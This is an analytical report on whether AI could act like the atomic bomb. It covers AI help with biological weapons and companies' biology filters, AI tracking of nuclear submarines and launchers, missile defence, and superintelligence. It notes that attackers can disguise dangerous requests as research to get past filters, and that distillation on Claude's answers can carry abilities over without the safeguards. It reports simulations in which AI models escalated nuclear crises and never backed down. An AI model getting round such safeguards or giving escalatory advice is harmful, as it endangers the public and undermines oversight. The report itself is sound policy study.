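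The remaining two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which are not contagious. One researcher catalogued venom molecules and built software to optimise them, and said the aim was to develop painkillers and other medicines. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe them only vaguely in progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and all five projects had possible medical uses. The covert access is limited evidence of bad intent, because Anthropic does not offer its models in some countries, and a scientist there with a harmless project would also have to hide their location. In 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, the company found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It withheld the names of institutions and countries, so outsiders cannot check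 its account.

Researchers with harmless intentions can still contribute to weapons. Anthropic cites the Soviet Biopreparat programme, which employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research, because their superiors had not told them the programme's purpose.

### What the companies restrict, and why

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic was not certain that Mythos 5 had crossed the first threshold, but treated it as if it had. It judged that the model had not crossed the second, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

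Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with almost all biology questions blocked. According to the company's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a smaller AI system checks each request and passes sensitive ones to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. In August the company narrowed the filter, which reduced these transfers by about 85 percent in its tests, but the filter still covers professional virology, toxicology and molecular design. The company said that Fable 5 could give a malicious user abilities unavailable elsewhere, and that skilled attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. It also cited an American intelligence assessment that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. The transfers do not remove all risk, since Opus 5 drafted the orthopoxvirus application.

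In 2025 OpenAI applied its biological safeguards to GPT-5 as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In 2026 it placed all three GPT-5.6 models in its "High" risk category, which is below the top category, "Critical". It gave the same rating to GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for biology research. GPT-6 Astra can refuse a wider range of requests from users whom OpenAI has flagged as high-risk, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

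These measures protect only models that the company controls. Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing its weights. Rivals can also train their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic found that this can transfer dangerous biological abilities even when the answers contain little biology, but the safeguards do not carry over.

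Developers also have to decide whether to release a model when similar ones are already available. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American company Reflection, describes a small trial that tested whether Beam would help a novice plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3 would. Anyone can already download Kimi K3, so the comparison measures how much Beam would add to the existing risk. If each developer compares its model only with the latest one available, every release may seem to add little risk while the total keeps rising.

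### Whether skill and equipment remain the barrier

Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, and its attempts to use biological weapons still failed. Its history supports the view that practical work is the main obstacle, as do the laboratory trials. A simple calculation shows why better information may not be enough. Suppose each of the five steps has a 50 percent chance of success:

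chance of success = 0.5^5 ≈ 3 percent

If AI made the first two steps certain to succeed, the chance would rise to 0.5^3, or 12.5 percent. To raise it further, AI would have to help with the physical steps.

AI may raise the risk of biological attacks. In a Massachusetts study, novices with AI learned to grow cells about six days sooner than those without it. Laboratory robots could also take over some of the work that requires steady hands. And AI might persuade more people to attempt attacks, so more would succeed even if each attempt were still likely to fail.

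The barrier seems to have remained for novices using the models of mid-2025. It offers much less protection against a government laboratory, which already has equipment and skilled staff. AI could save such a laboratory months of planning, but the laboratory might have been able to make a biological weapon without it.

### Whether a pathogen could serve a state as the bomb does

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons for the United States in 1969, saying that they had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences". AI does not obviously make them more predictable or controllable. A contagious pathogen could easily pass the test of *scale*, but it fails the test of *certainty* because an outbreak takes weeks or months to grow and may die out early. Chemical weapons act within minutes, but wind can disperse them and soldiers can wear masks.

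A contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. A government could vaccinate its own people first, but a campaign that large would be hard to hide, and the pathogen might mutate until the vaccine no longer worked. AI might speed up vaccine development for both the attacker and the victim.

A pathogen would also be hard to use for *coercion*. Unlike the atomic tests at Bikini, a demonstration would help rivals defend themselves by letting them start work on a vaccine. The state that staged it would also be admitting that it had violated the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans such weapons. The Soviet Union kept its programme secret after signing the treaty, but a secret weapon cannot deter anyone. A desperate government might still threaten to start a pandemic if it were about to fall. Brodie argued that nuclear retaliation did not have to be certain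 for the threat of it to have some effect, and the same would be true of a threatened pandemic.

A pathogen also would not give a state a *decisive advantage* over a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival would have weeks to look for the source of the outbreak before deciding whether to retaliate. These objections hardly apply to a group that wants to kill as many people as possible and does not care about its own survival. AI-designed pathogens are therefore more like the atomic bomb in the danger they pose to the public than in their usefulness to states.

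### Whether it would be a software weapon

The UN classes biological and chemical weapons as weapons of mass destruction, but they are not software-driven, because nobody can change how a pathogen behaves after its release by sending it new code. A genome is a kind of code, and a laboratory can turn a file into DNA, but changing the file does not change the viruses that already exist. Each new version requires more laboratory work.

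A pathogen designed with AI is therefore better described as an old kind of weapon that has become easier to obtain. This description fits less well if AI designs something that no human expert could have, because the software would then have provided a new weapon as well as easier access to an old one. Even so, the harm would come from the organism. Code used in a cyberattack can cause damage as soon as it runs on the victim's machines, but a file containing a genome is harmless until someone makes the virus. The virus can then copy itself, so its makers do not face a shortage like that of enriched uranium.

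## AI used to find, destroy or block nuclear weapons

A nuclear-armed state attacked with hacking, drones or pathogens could still destroy the attacker's cities in return. Software that removed this ability would rival the atomic bomb, because its owner could threaten a nuclear-armed state without fearing nuclear retaliation.

A *second strike* is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered an attack. An attacker trying to prevent one would begin with *counterforce*, an attack on the opponent's nuclear weapons instead of its cities. The attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate or shoot down the missiles that survived.

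### Why the second strike has deterred attack

Brodie argued that fear of retaliation deters a first strike. This holds only if enough of the victim's weapons survive the strike, so nuclear states protect theirs in several ways. The United States divides its weapons between underground silos, submarines and bombers, while Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks.

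In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview published in March 2026, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that a secure second-strike capability limits what even a much stronger state can demand of the country that has it. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little leverage over Russia on matters for which Russia would risk nuclear war.

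Second-strike forces have not always been equally safe. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at following Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Govind Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* cites a secret American study from 1983 which found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. But an attacker would have had to destroy the silos, submarines and mobile missiles at the same time.

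### How close to perfect a first strike must be

Suppose a rival has 100 launchers and a first strike destroys each of them with a probability of 0.97:

average number of survivors = 100 × 0.03 = 3

chance that none survives = 0.97^100 ≈ 5 percent

Three surviving missiles could destroy three cities, or more if each carried several warheads. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying all 100 launchers, the attacker needs a 0.95^(1/100), or about 99.95 percent, chance of destroying each one. Its failure rate would have to fall from one launcher in 33 to about one in 1,950.

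Firing two warheads at each launcher would raise the chance of destroying it to 99.91 percent, and the chance that none of the 100 survives to about 91 percent, if the warheads' misses were independent. They would not be independent if the attacker had the wrong location for a launcher, because both warheads would be aimed at the same wrong place.

Failures can also be linked across the whole attack. In each row of the table, three launchers survive on average, but the risks differ greatly.

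| How the failures are related | Chance that none survives | Chance that all 100 survive |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 5% | Practically zero |
| A 2% chance that a shared fault ruins the whole attack; other failures independent | 35% | 2% |
| A shared fault causes every failure | 97% | 3% |

Linked failures make complete success more likely, but they also create a real chance that the attack destroys nothing. Just as one flaw can affect every drone that runs the same software, one kind of netting might hide every launcher from the same image-recognition model. A defender who discovers this can use the netting on purpose.

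The attacker would also have trouble measuring its system's reliability. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is low enough, it would need nearly 6,000 successful trials in a row. It could practise on its own trucks and submarines, but a realistic trial against the rival's forces might look like the start of a war.

Strategists disagree about whether the attack has to be perfect. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal would achieve little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. Supporters of *damage limitation*, which has long been American policy, answer that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. A leader who could accept a few losses would need a much less reliable system, but better technology cannot settle how many cities a government would be willing to lose.

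### Tracking missile submarines

Seawater blocks radar and most radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it and shipping adds noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided underwater. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so a first strike that missed even one submarine could fail.

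AI could help find submarines by combining signals that are too weak to be useful separately, such as faint sounds, the disturbance a steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field, and the slight wake a moving submarine can leave on the surface. Peck (2026) reports in *US Navy tests AI-powered submarine hunter* that the navy tested AI-powered sonar during that year's Rim of the Pacific exercise.

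*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan. Many radar satellites would watch for submarine wakes, and other satellites would use lasers to look for submarines down to 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found.

The drones are necessary because a single sighting soon goes out of date. If a submarine can move in any direction, the area it might be in grows with the square of the time:

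search area = π × (speed × time since the last sighting)^2

At 10 kilometres an hour, the area is about 314 square kilometres after one hour and more than 31,000 after ten. Bombarding an area that large would take a great many nuclear warheads.

Drones have difficulty following submarines because they need enough energy to keep up for weeks and cannot easily report their position through water. *Underwater arms race puts US naval supremacy at risk* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Bruce Jones of the Brookings Institution on the "basic problems of physics" that limit the range, speed and communications of such drones. Better software could help a drone navigate alone, but it would not remove these limits. The Orca, a very large American underwater drone, is about five years behind schedule.

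Studies of the subject reach opposite conclusions. Among those that expect nuclear forces to become more vulnerable, the Australian National University's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020) looked about 30 years ahead and judged that missile submarines would probably lose their present advantages. Gottemoeller's *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) argued that sensors everywhere and the analysis of very large amounts of data were making submarines and mobile missiles vulnerable.

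Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined the technologies in this debate and found that only using AI to process passive sonar sounds would improve detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thought it highly unlikely that a threat to missile submarines would appear in the coming decades. Brookings' *AI below the waterline* (2026) likewise concluded that physics keeps the seas far from transparent for now. If Sanchez is right, the satellites in Pimpale's plan would contribute little.

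Forecasts that cover decades depend on how fast science advances. A paper by OpenAI describes a thought experiment in which, by 2030, AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring as much progress as a century at the old pace. For Sanchez's forecast to fail, progress would have to speed up in this way.

Geography also helps protect missile submarines. Russian and Chinese ones can stay near home, where their own forces protect them. According to Clark and Walton, analysts at the Hudson Institute, both countries have filled these waters with sensors, backed by ships and aircraft that can attack intruders. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, expects new technology to protect missile submarines more than it threatens them, because of geography and oceanography.

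Graham and Singer report in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent* that China is also building a sensor network from the seabed to space across the western Pacific. The network probably threatens American submarines operating near China more than it threatens missile submarines, which can hide elsewhere in the Pacific or in the Atlantic. Defenders can also play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers to mislead sensors. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests using underwater drones that imitate a submarine's behaviour.

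### Tracking launchers on the road

A missile truck is easier to see than a submarine, but its crew can park it in a tunnel or under a bridge and move it at night. Finding one is the kind of job Maven already does. For a first strike, software would have to find all of them at the same time, deep inside the rival's territory.

AI is well suited to finding missile launchers because states have many pictures of them to train models on, including some from military parades in Beijing. Radar satellites can also take images through clouds and at night.

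Winter-Levy notes that in most public models of such an attack, the attacker bombards the whole area where a truck might be. AI would reduce the number of warheads needed by keeping that area small. Suppose a truck travels at 60 kilometres an hour and one warhead can destroy it anywhere within 20 square kilometres. Ten minutes after the last sighting, the truck could be anywhere in a circle of 314 square kilometres, which would take about 16 warheads to cover. After two minutes, one would be enough. The real areas would be smaller because roads would limit where the truck could go, but the example shows why frequent sightings matter.

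The defender can enlarge the area again by driving faster. Driving 50 percent faster makes the area 2.25 times as large. Netting over roads can hide trucks, and decoys can use up the attacker's warheads. If a state had 100 launchers and 900 convincing decoys, an attacker who could not tell them apart would need at least 1,000 warheads. China has about 600 warheads in total. In a war, the defender could also destroy some of the satellites and move its launchers while the attacker could not see them.

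None of these measures requires AI as good as the attacker's. AI can also make decoys more convincing. Both armies in Ukraine already use decoys that copy the appearance, heat and radar signals of real equipment, and the Modern War Institute expects AI to help with both hiding and searching.

The launchers are most vulnerable in peacetime, when Russia and China usually keep them in garrisons at known locations. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack more feasible than one during a crisis. A surprise attack would need little AI to find the launchers. A state worried about such an attack could keep more launchers on the road, but this would cost more and increase the risk of accidents.

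### Shooting down the missiles that survive

A missile fired from Russia or China takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. In that time the defence has to detect the launch, track warheads flying at about 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. AI could predict their paths more accurately and help tell warheads from decoys. But the models would have to be trained on data from a rival's missile tests, and the rival can make its tests misleading if it knows others are watching.

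According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 percent chance of a hit. If one submarine launched 200 warheads, the interceptors would stop about 24. Against three single-warhead missiles without decoys, the defence could fire 14 interceptors at each and would almost certainly stop all three, unless the interceptors shared a fault. Missile defence is therefore much more useful after a successful first strike than against a full attack.

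Pimpale argues that AI could make a much larger defence affordable by changing the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the price of adding a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence will run out of money first. The defence would gain the advantage if AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million.

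In this example, the interceptor's price would have to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even that may be optimistic. At the two rocket companies he examined, research, development and administration made up about 50 to 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that work for nothing, costs would fall to between a third and a half of their present level. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to cut production costs by 68 to 80 percent. Pimpale replies that the price of bought-in parts includes a lot of engineering work, which AI could also make cheaper.

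At any moment, most space-based interceptors are over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on an internet forum, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile soon after launch. Pimpale imagines a fleet of about 100,000. If the requirement grew in proportion to the number of missiles, that fleet could stop about 60 launched together from one region. This might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike, but a full Russian attack would overwhelm it.

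A rival would also have time to respond. The same essay cites an official estimate of three years to build Golden Dome, the American missile defence project, and describes that estimate as generous. During those years the rival could build more missiles and decoys. It could also use weapons that avoid the defence, such as Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing, or a bomb smuggled into a port.

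### Blocking the order to retaliate

Nuclear weapons are useless to a defender who cannot order their launch in time. The network that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders is called *nuclear command, control and communications*. The United States' network includes satellites, radars, bunkers and aircraft. Lalwani counts more than 150 systems in it, and the Modern War Institute counts more than 250.

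Time matters most for silos, because the attacker knows where they are. A state can save its silo-based missiles by firing them before the incoming warheads land, which is called *launch on warning*. Sensors have to detect the attack, leaders have to believe the warning and choose a response, and crews have to receive and carry out the order. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast might arrive in ten minutes or less, while leaders might need 15 minutes or more to decide. Even a few minutes' delay could prevent the silo-based missiles from launching in time.

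AI could find flaws in warning or communication software that would let an attacker cause such a delay. Pimpale thinks it unlikely that hacking could completely disable launch on warning, but he expects AI to help confuse leaders or make them doubt the warning. He notes in a longer analysis that short-warning attacks rely mostly on existing submarines and missiles, so this part of a first strike depends least on AI.

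Sending orders to submarines is harder than sending them to silos. Only very-low-frequency radio waves penetrate seawater, and the transmitters on land are large, easy targets. The American backup is an aircraft with a long trailing antenna, but it transmits at about a ninth of a land station's power, so an attacker might be able to jam it. Silos can receive orders through buried cables, which are cheap to duplicate.

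Cutting off a submarine's communications would probably delay its retaliation rather than prevent it. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack has destroyed the country. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Winter-Levy writes that it is designed to retaliate automatically if the leadership is dead. Pimpale writes that it instead passes the authority to launch to officers in a bunker, because Soviet planners thought full automation made the risk of accidental war too high.

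Defenders also have physical protection. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, and many nuclear systems have no connection to the internet. An attacker's code would need to stay hidden inside these systems for a long time, and the attacker would have no realistic way to test it. A defender that found the code could repair the flaw it exploited and might conclude that an attack was coming. Acton (2018) warned that a state could think code meant only for spying was a weapon, especially in systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces.

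### Where the forecasts differ

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) helped popularise the phrase "transparent ocean" in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They list it among several AI-made "superweapons" that might end mutual nuclear deterrence, along with the ability to locate every mobile launcher and a missile defence that stops any retaliation. Such a breakthrough could give one state a "strategic monopoly", meaning complete dominance over its rivals. They present these as possibilities, and the passage does not explain how AI would overcome the physics of seawater. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites their ideas about disarming strikes as an example of hype.

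In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who first builds *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. In their view, the winner of that race will not rule the world if deterrence survives, and a collapse of deterrence would be gravely dangerous whoever wins. They are unsure whether it will survive, but think that nuclear arsenals might resist AGI partly because they are technologically simple. The first atomic bombs contained no computers, and nobody can hack a weapon that is not connected to anything.

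They add that nuclear weapons have never deterred every kind of war. The American arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because a threat to start a nuclear war over the invasion would not have been credible. A state with AGI might therefore win many wars fought through or against smaller countries while its rivals kept their nuclear weapons. That would be a large military advantage, but it would not meet the test for a decisive one.

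Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, while Pimpale thinks a large lead in AI could. They agree on most of the technical obstacles but disagree about whether the leading state could build and use new systems faster than its rival could adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect rivals to keep up in most circumstances, because netting, decoys and extra launchers are cheap and do not require advanced AI. Pimpale expects the leader's lower costs and faster research to outpace such measures, and estimates that ending deterrence would take the leader two to five years after it gained a sufficient lead.

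Neither side rules out the other's case. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that very rapid progress in AI could leave one state vulnerable for a time, although governments would probably need time to test and adopt new systems. Pimpale accepts that defenders can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly. According to the forum essay, the outcome may also depend on the rival. China has its own AI industry and could probably strengthen it in the time its arsenal gives it, whereas Russia has almost no AI industry.

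The large construction projects are the weakest part of Pimpale's case. A hundred thousand interceptors need launch sites, factories and materials, even if designing them becomes cheap, and a rival would see the construction years before the interceptors were ready. Software that finds launchers in data a state already collects is a more serious possibility, because other countries might not notice that it had improved. But the state could not use the software for coercion without revealing it, and its rival could then hide its weapons differently.

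Any leader would also have to trust the system enough to use it. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that AI had located all of China's nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the bomb, partly because its leaders did not want to start another war. Pimpale thinks future leaders might be less reluctant, because very accurate missiles with small warheads could destroy an arsenal while killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions. Such an attack could fail the test of scale and still give the attacker a decisive advantage.

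### What doubt alone could do

A state that suspects a rival may soon be able to find its nuclear weapons has reason to act early, so it can become more dangerous even while its second-strike capability is intact. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* treats technical progress and beliefs about that progress as separate influences on the nuclear risks that states take.

The simplest response is to build a larger arsenal. In the first example above, an average of three out of 100 launchers survived, so six out of 200 would. The rival may then build more weapons to cover the new targets. China's arsenal grew from a little over 200 warheads in 2020 to about 600 in 2025, according to Pentagon estimates cited by Pimpale. There is no good evidence that fear of AI caused this growth, but such fear would be another reason to continue it.

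A state can also plan to launch sooner. Russia announced in 2024 that it could use nuclear weapons if it had reliable information that a massive air and space attack was crossing its border, and a Chinese military document allows retaliation before enemy warheads land. Launching early protects missiles from a first strike but makes false alarms more dangerous. In 1980 the American national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard that hundreds of missiles were on their way. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a second call that the warning was a mistake. Three years later, sunlight reflected from clouds caused Soviet satellites to falsely report a missile launch.

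If a government fears that an attack could kill its leaders or cut their communications, it may let more people order a launch. Goldstein and Salib suggest the United States might do this if AI-guided drones could assassinate the president. They also imagine states building automatic systems that launch unless someone regularly cancels the order. Both measures would make retaliation more certain but also raise the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its nuclear command system.

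### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the retired American general Shanahan (2025) takes this as evidence of a growing international consensus. Russia's position is less clear. It is developing Poseidon as an autonomous weapon, and the Modern War Institute writes that no other country has expressed willingness to deploy fully autonomous nuclear-armed systems.

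Herbert Lin of Stanford University has noted that commitments to keep humans "in the loop" often do not specify whether they cover early warning or recommendations about targets. Under such a commitment, a person could formally approve every launch and still depend entirely on software to judge whether an attack was under way. At Minab, human approval did not prevent a strike based on outdated data, and a leader facing a possible nuclear attack would have only minutes to check the information.

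One reason for caution is how AI models behave in simulations. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models were often willing to use nuclear weapons, although they rarely chose an all-out nuclear attack. None of them ever gave in or withdrew, even when losing. These results suggest that a model's advice in a crisis could be more aggressive than its users expect. However, the models were playing a game with winners and losers, so their choices do not show what they would recommend to a real government.

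Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that, by September 2026, the nuclear powers had not agreed on what human control means in practice or how to check that others maintain it. He proposed a formal commitment by the major nuclear states, regular reports on their use of AI in nuclear operations, and automatic barriers in command systems to stop AI from causing escalation. The Irregular Warfare Center reported that an earlier American declaration on the responsible military use of AI remained in force but was receiving little attention. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February.

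## Superintelligent AI and decisive military advantage

In the broadest comparison with the atomic bomb, the software equivalent would be an AI that could invent and run many kinds of weapons, so that a rival who countered one would soon face another. By contrast, a rival can look for a way to counter any single capability, such as hacking tools, drone fleets, pathogens or software that finds missile launchers. The argument usually concerns *superintelligence*, a still hypothetical AI that would far surpass the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

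### The Gulf War as a model

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and widely cited version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and expected them to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, an army with horses and rifles would have tanks within a couple of years and nuclear missiles a couple of years after that.

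Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, roughly matched its opponents in troops and tanks, and had plenty of time to dig in. The ground war lasted 100 hours. By his figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the result to the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead in technology such as guided weapons, sensors and night sights. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

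For so short a lead to be worth so much, progress would have to become much faster:

technological lead = lead in time × increase in the pace of progress

If progress became ten times faster, a two-year lead would equal 20 years of progress at the old pace, and a six-month lead would equal five. For a six-month lead to equal 20 years, progress would have to become 40 times faster.

The Gulf War also differs from a race in AI in two important ways. The coalition had already built its better weapons and trained crews to use them, while a lead in AI consists at first of software and designs. And Iraq had no nuclear weapons. The full argument therefore needs four premises:

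1. AI comes to do research better than people.
2. This speeds up progress in AI itself, and then in military technology.
3. The leading state turns the new designs into fielded forces before its rivals catch up.
4. Those forces overcome the rivals' nuclear deterrents.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) explains why gradual progress in AI would probably not give one state a decisive military advantage. Other states could keep up through their own projects, or could see the advantage coming and interfere before the leader's project succeeded. A decisive advantage would require a sudden jump in military capability, like the one the atomic bomb brought in 1945.

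### Wonder weapons and superweapons

Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, made a more modest claim in testimony to a Senate subcommittee in March 2025, drawing on a paper he had written with Joel Predd. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre warned that advanced AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives a large advantage to whoever has it first. His example is an AI so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that its owner could launch a cyberattack and leave the victim unable to hack back. The victim might still have nuclear missiles to retaliate with.

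Hendrycks and colleagues call this lower level of advantage "subnuclear dominance". A state that had it could subdue its opponents in many situations without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Their candidates include a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure, devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and new kinds of drone. They also imagine a "fog of war machine", an AI that uses elaborate deceptions to hide a state's intentions and abilities. They describe the weapons' possible effects but not how to build them.

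Hendrycks and colleagues describe superintelligence as a way to speed up all military innovation. They suggest that a state with sole possession of it might be as overwhelming as the Spanish conquistadors were to the Aztecs. But technology alone did not decide that conquest. The Spanish also had thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents, so the comparison supports the argument less than it appears to.

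### Whether AI can do research better than people

AI already does a large share of the work in AI research, including writing most of the code at the leading laboratories. Clark (2026) reports in *Automating AI Research* that engineers and researchers are handing AI larger and more important pieces of work. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he can observe this closely but also benefits if people believe it.

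Mathematics provides more independent evidence, because other people and computers can check a proof. AI settled several famous open problems in 2026. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* lists one, an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in discrete geometry. A companion article reports that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began to predict that extremely rapid AI progress was imminent.

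AI can resolve a famous conjecture, but the same models do worse at much ordinary research. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that none met its standard for employees on any task. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and overlook the most important findings.

A likely reason is that a proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it quickly. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), concludes from the past two decades that if researchers can measure success at a task, they can train AI to do it, given enough computing power and data. It is much harder to measure whether a research question is worth asking.

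Only some problems in military research give fast, clear feedback. A program that steers a simulated drone can be tested within minutes, and AI models have already improved such programs through trial and error. But nobody can quickly measure whether a new sonar will work in a war against an opponent who is trying to fool it. The first premise is therefore already partly true for problems with fast, clear feedback, but much less so for the rest. This may change. Pruet and colleagues note that researchers find ways to make more complex problems measurable every year.

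### Whether progress in AI would feed on itself

If AI does AI research, each new model can help to build a better one. The theory of an *intelligence explosion* is that this feedback would make progress extremely fast. Suppose a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation halves the time needed for the next:

12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 24 months

If each generation of AI took half as long to develop as the last, starting at 12 months, any number of generations could in principle arrive within two years. But suppose that four months of each cycle go to training runs and experiments that better ideas cannot shorten, and only the other eight months halve each time. The generations would then take 12, 8, 6 and 5 months, approaching a minimum of four. Progress would still speed up greatly, but only to about three times its initial rate.

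Much of the disagreement is about whether such a limit exists. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes the reasoning of people who expect the first state with superintelligence to dominate all others. In their view, AI could overcome a shortage of computing power by designing faster chips and speeding up their production. They also expect the leader's AI to improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead would keep growing. However, new chips require factories, so feedback through chip production would be slower than feedback through software alone.

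*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that automating AI research is not sufficient for superintelligence. The title alludes to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people target it. AI systems that worked to raise their successors' test scores might produce models that were excellent at the tests but little better at designing a submarine.

Faster AI research would also have to lead to faster military research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. But AI experts are not necessarily good judges of how fast other technologies can advance.

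Pruet and colleagues apply their thought experiment, in which undersea sensing advances ten times faster, to the United States' twelve planned Columbia-class submarines. By the time the last submarine was deployed, the science would already be 50 years ahead of where planners had expected it to be when that submarine retired. But Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science, and no sound way to project them into the future.

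Opinions differ on how much AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn that AI could slow science in some cases, because researchers may keep a wrong theory for longer if AI makes good predictions from it. The evidence so far supports a substantial speed-up in some fields, but it does not establish a general tenfold one.

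### From a design to a fielded force

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society slowly, as earlier technologies did. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes three stages, which are inventing a method, developing it into products, and people adopting those products and adapting to them. A high test score belongs to the first stage and does not show that a product is useful. A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls the obstacles along the way "speed limits", which include building products, changing how organisations work and dealing with regulation.

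These limits concern AI's effect on the economy, but armies face similar obstacles, which the political scientist James Fearon describes in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even if an AI has a brilliant idea for a drone swarm, someone still has to build factories and organise production, and the armed forces then have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the drones. The people involved want different things and often know things that the others do not, so a more intelligent AI cannot resolve their conflicts by calculation alone.

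This view has some historical support. Mitre cited the political scientist Michael Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power* for the point that adopting a military technology matters more than inventing it first. Jeffrey Ding's research on past industrial revolutions, summarised in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), reached a similar conclusion about whole economies. The great powers that gained most were those whose institutions could spread a new technology widely, not always those that pioneered it. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, made a similar point to Pruet and colleagues, comparing having a technology but being unable to adopt it to being offered a feast with one's jaw wired shut.

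The atomic bomb was partly an exception, because the American air force could drop it from a type of bomber it already flew and did not have to reorganise first. A new cyberattack could be an exception for the same reason, since a state that already has hackers and computers can use it without building anything.

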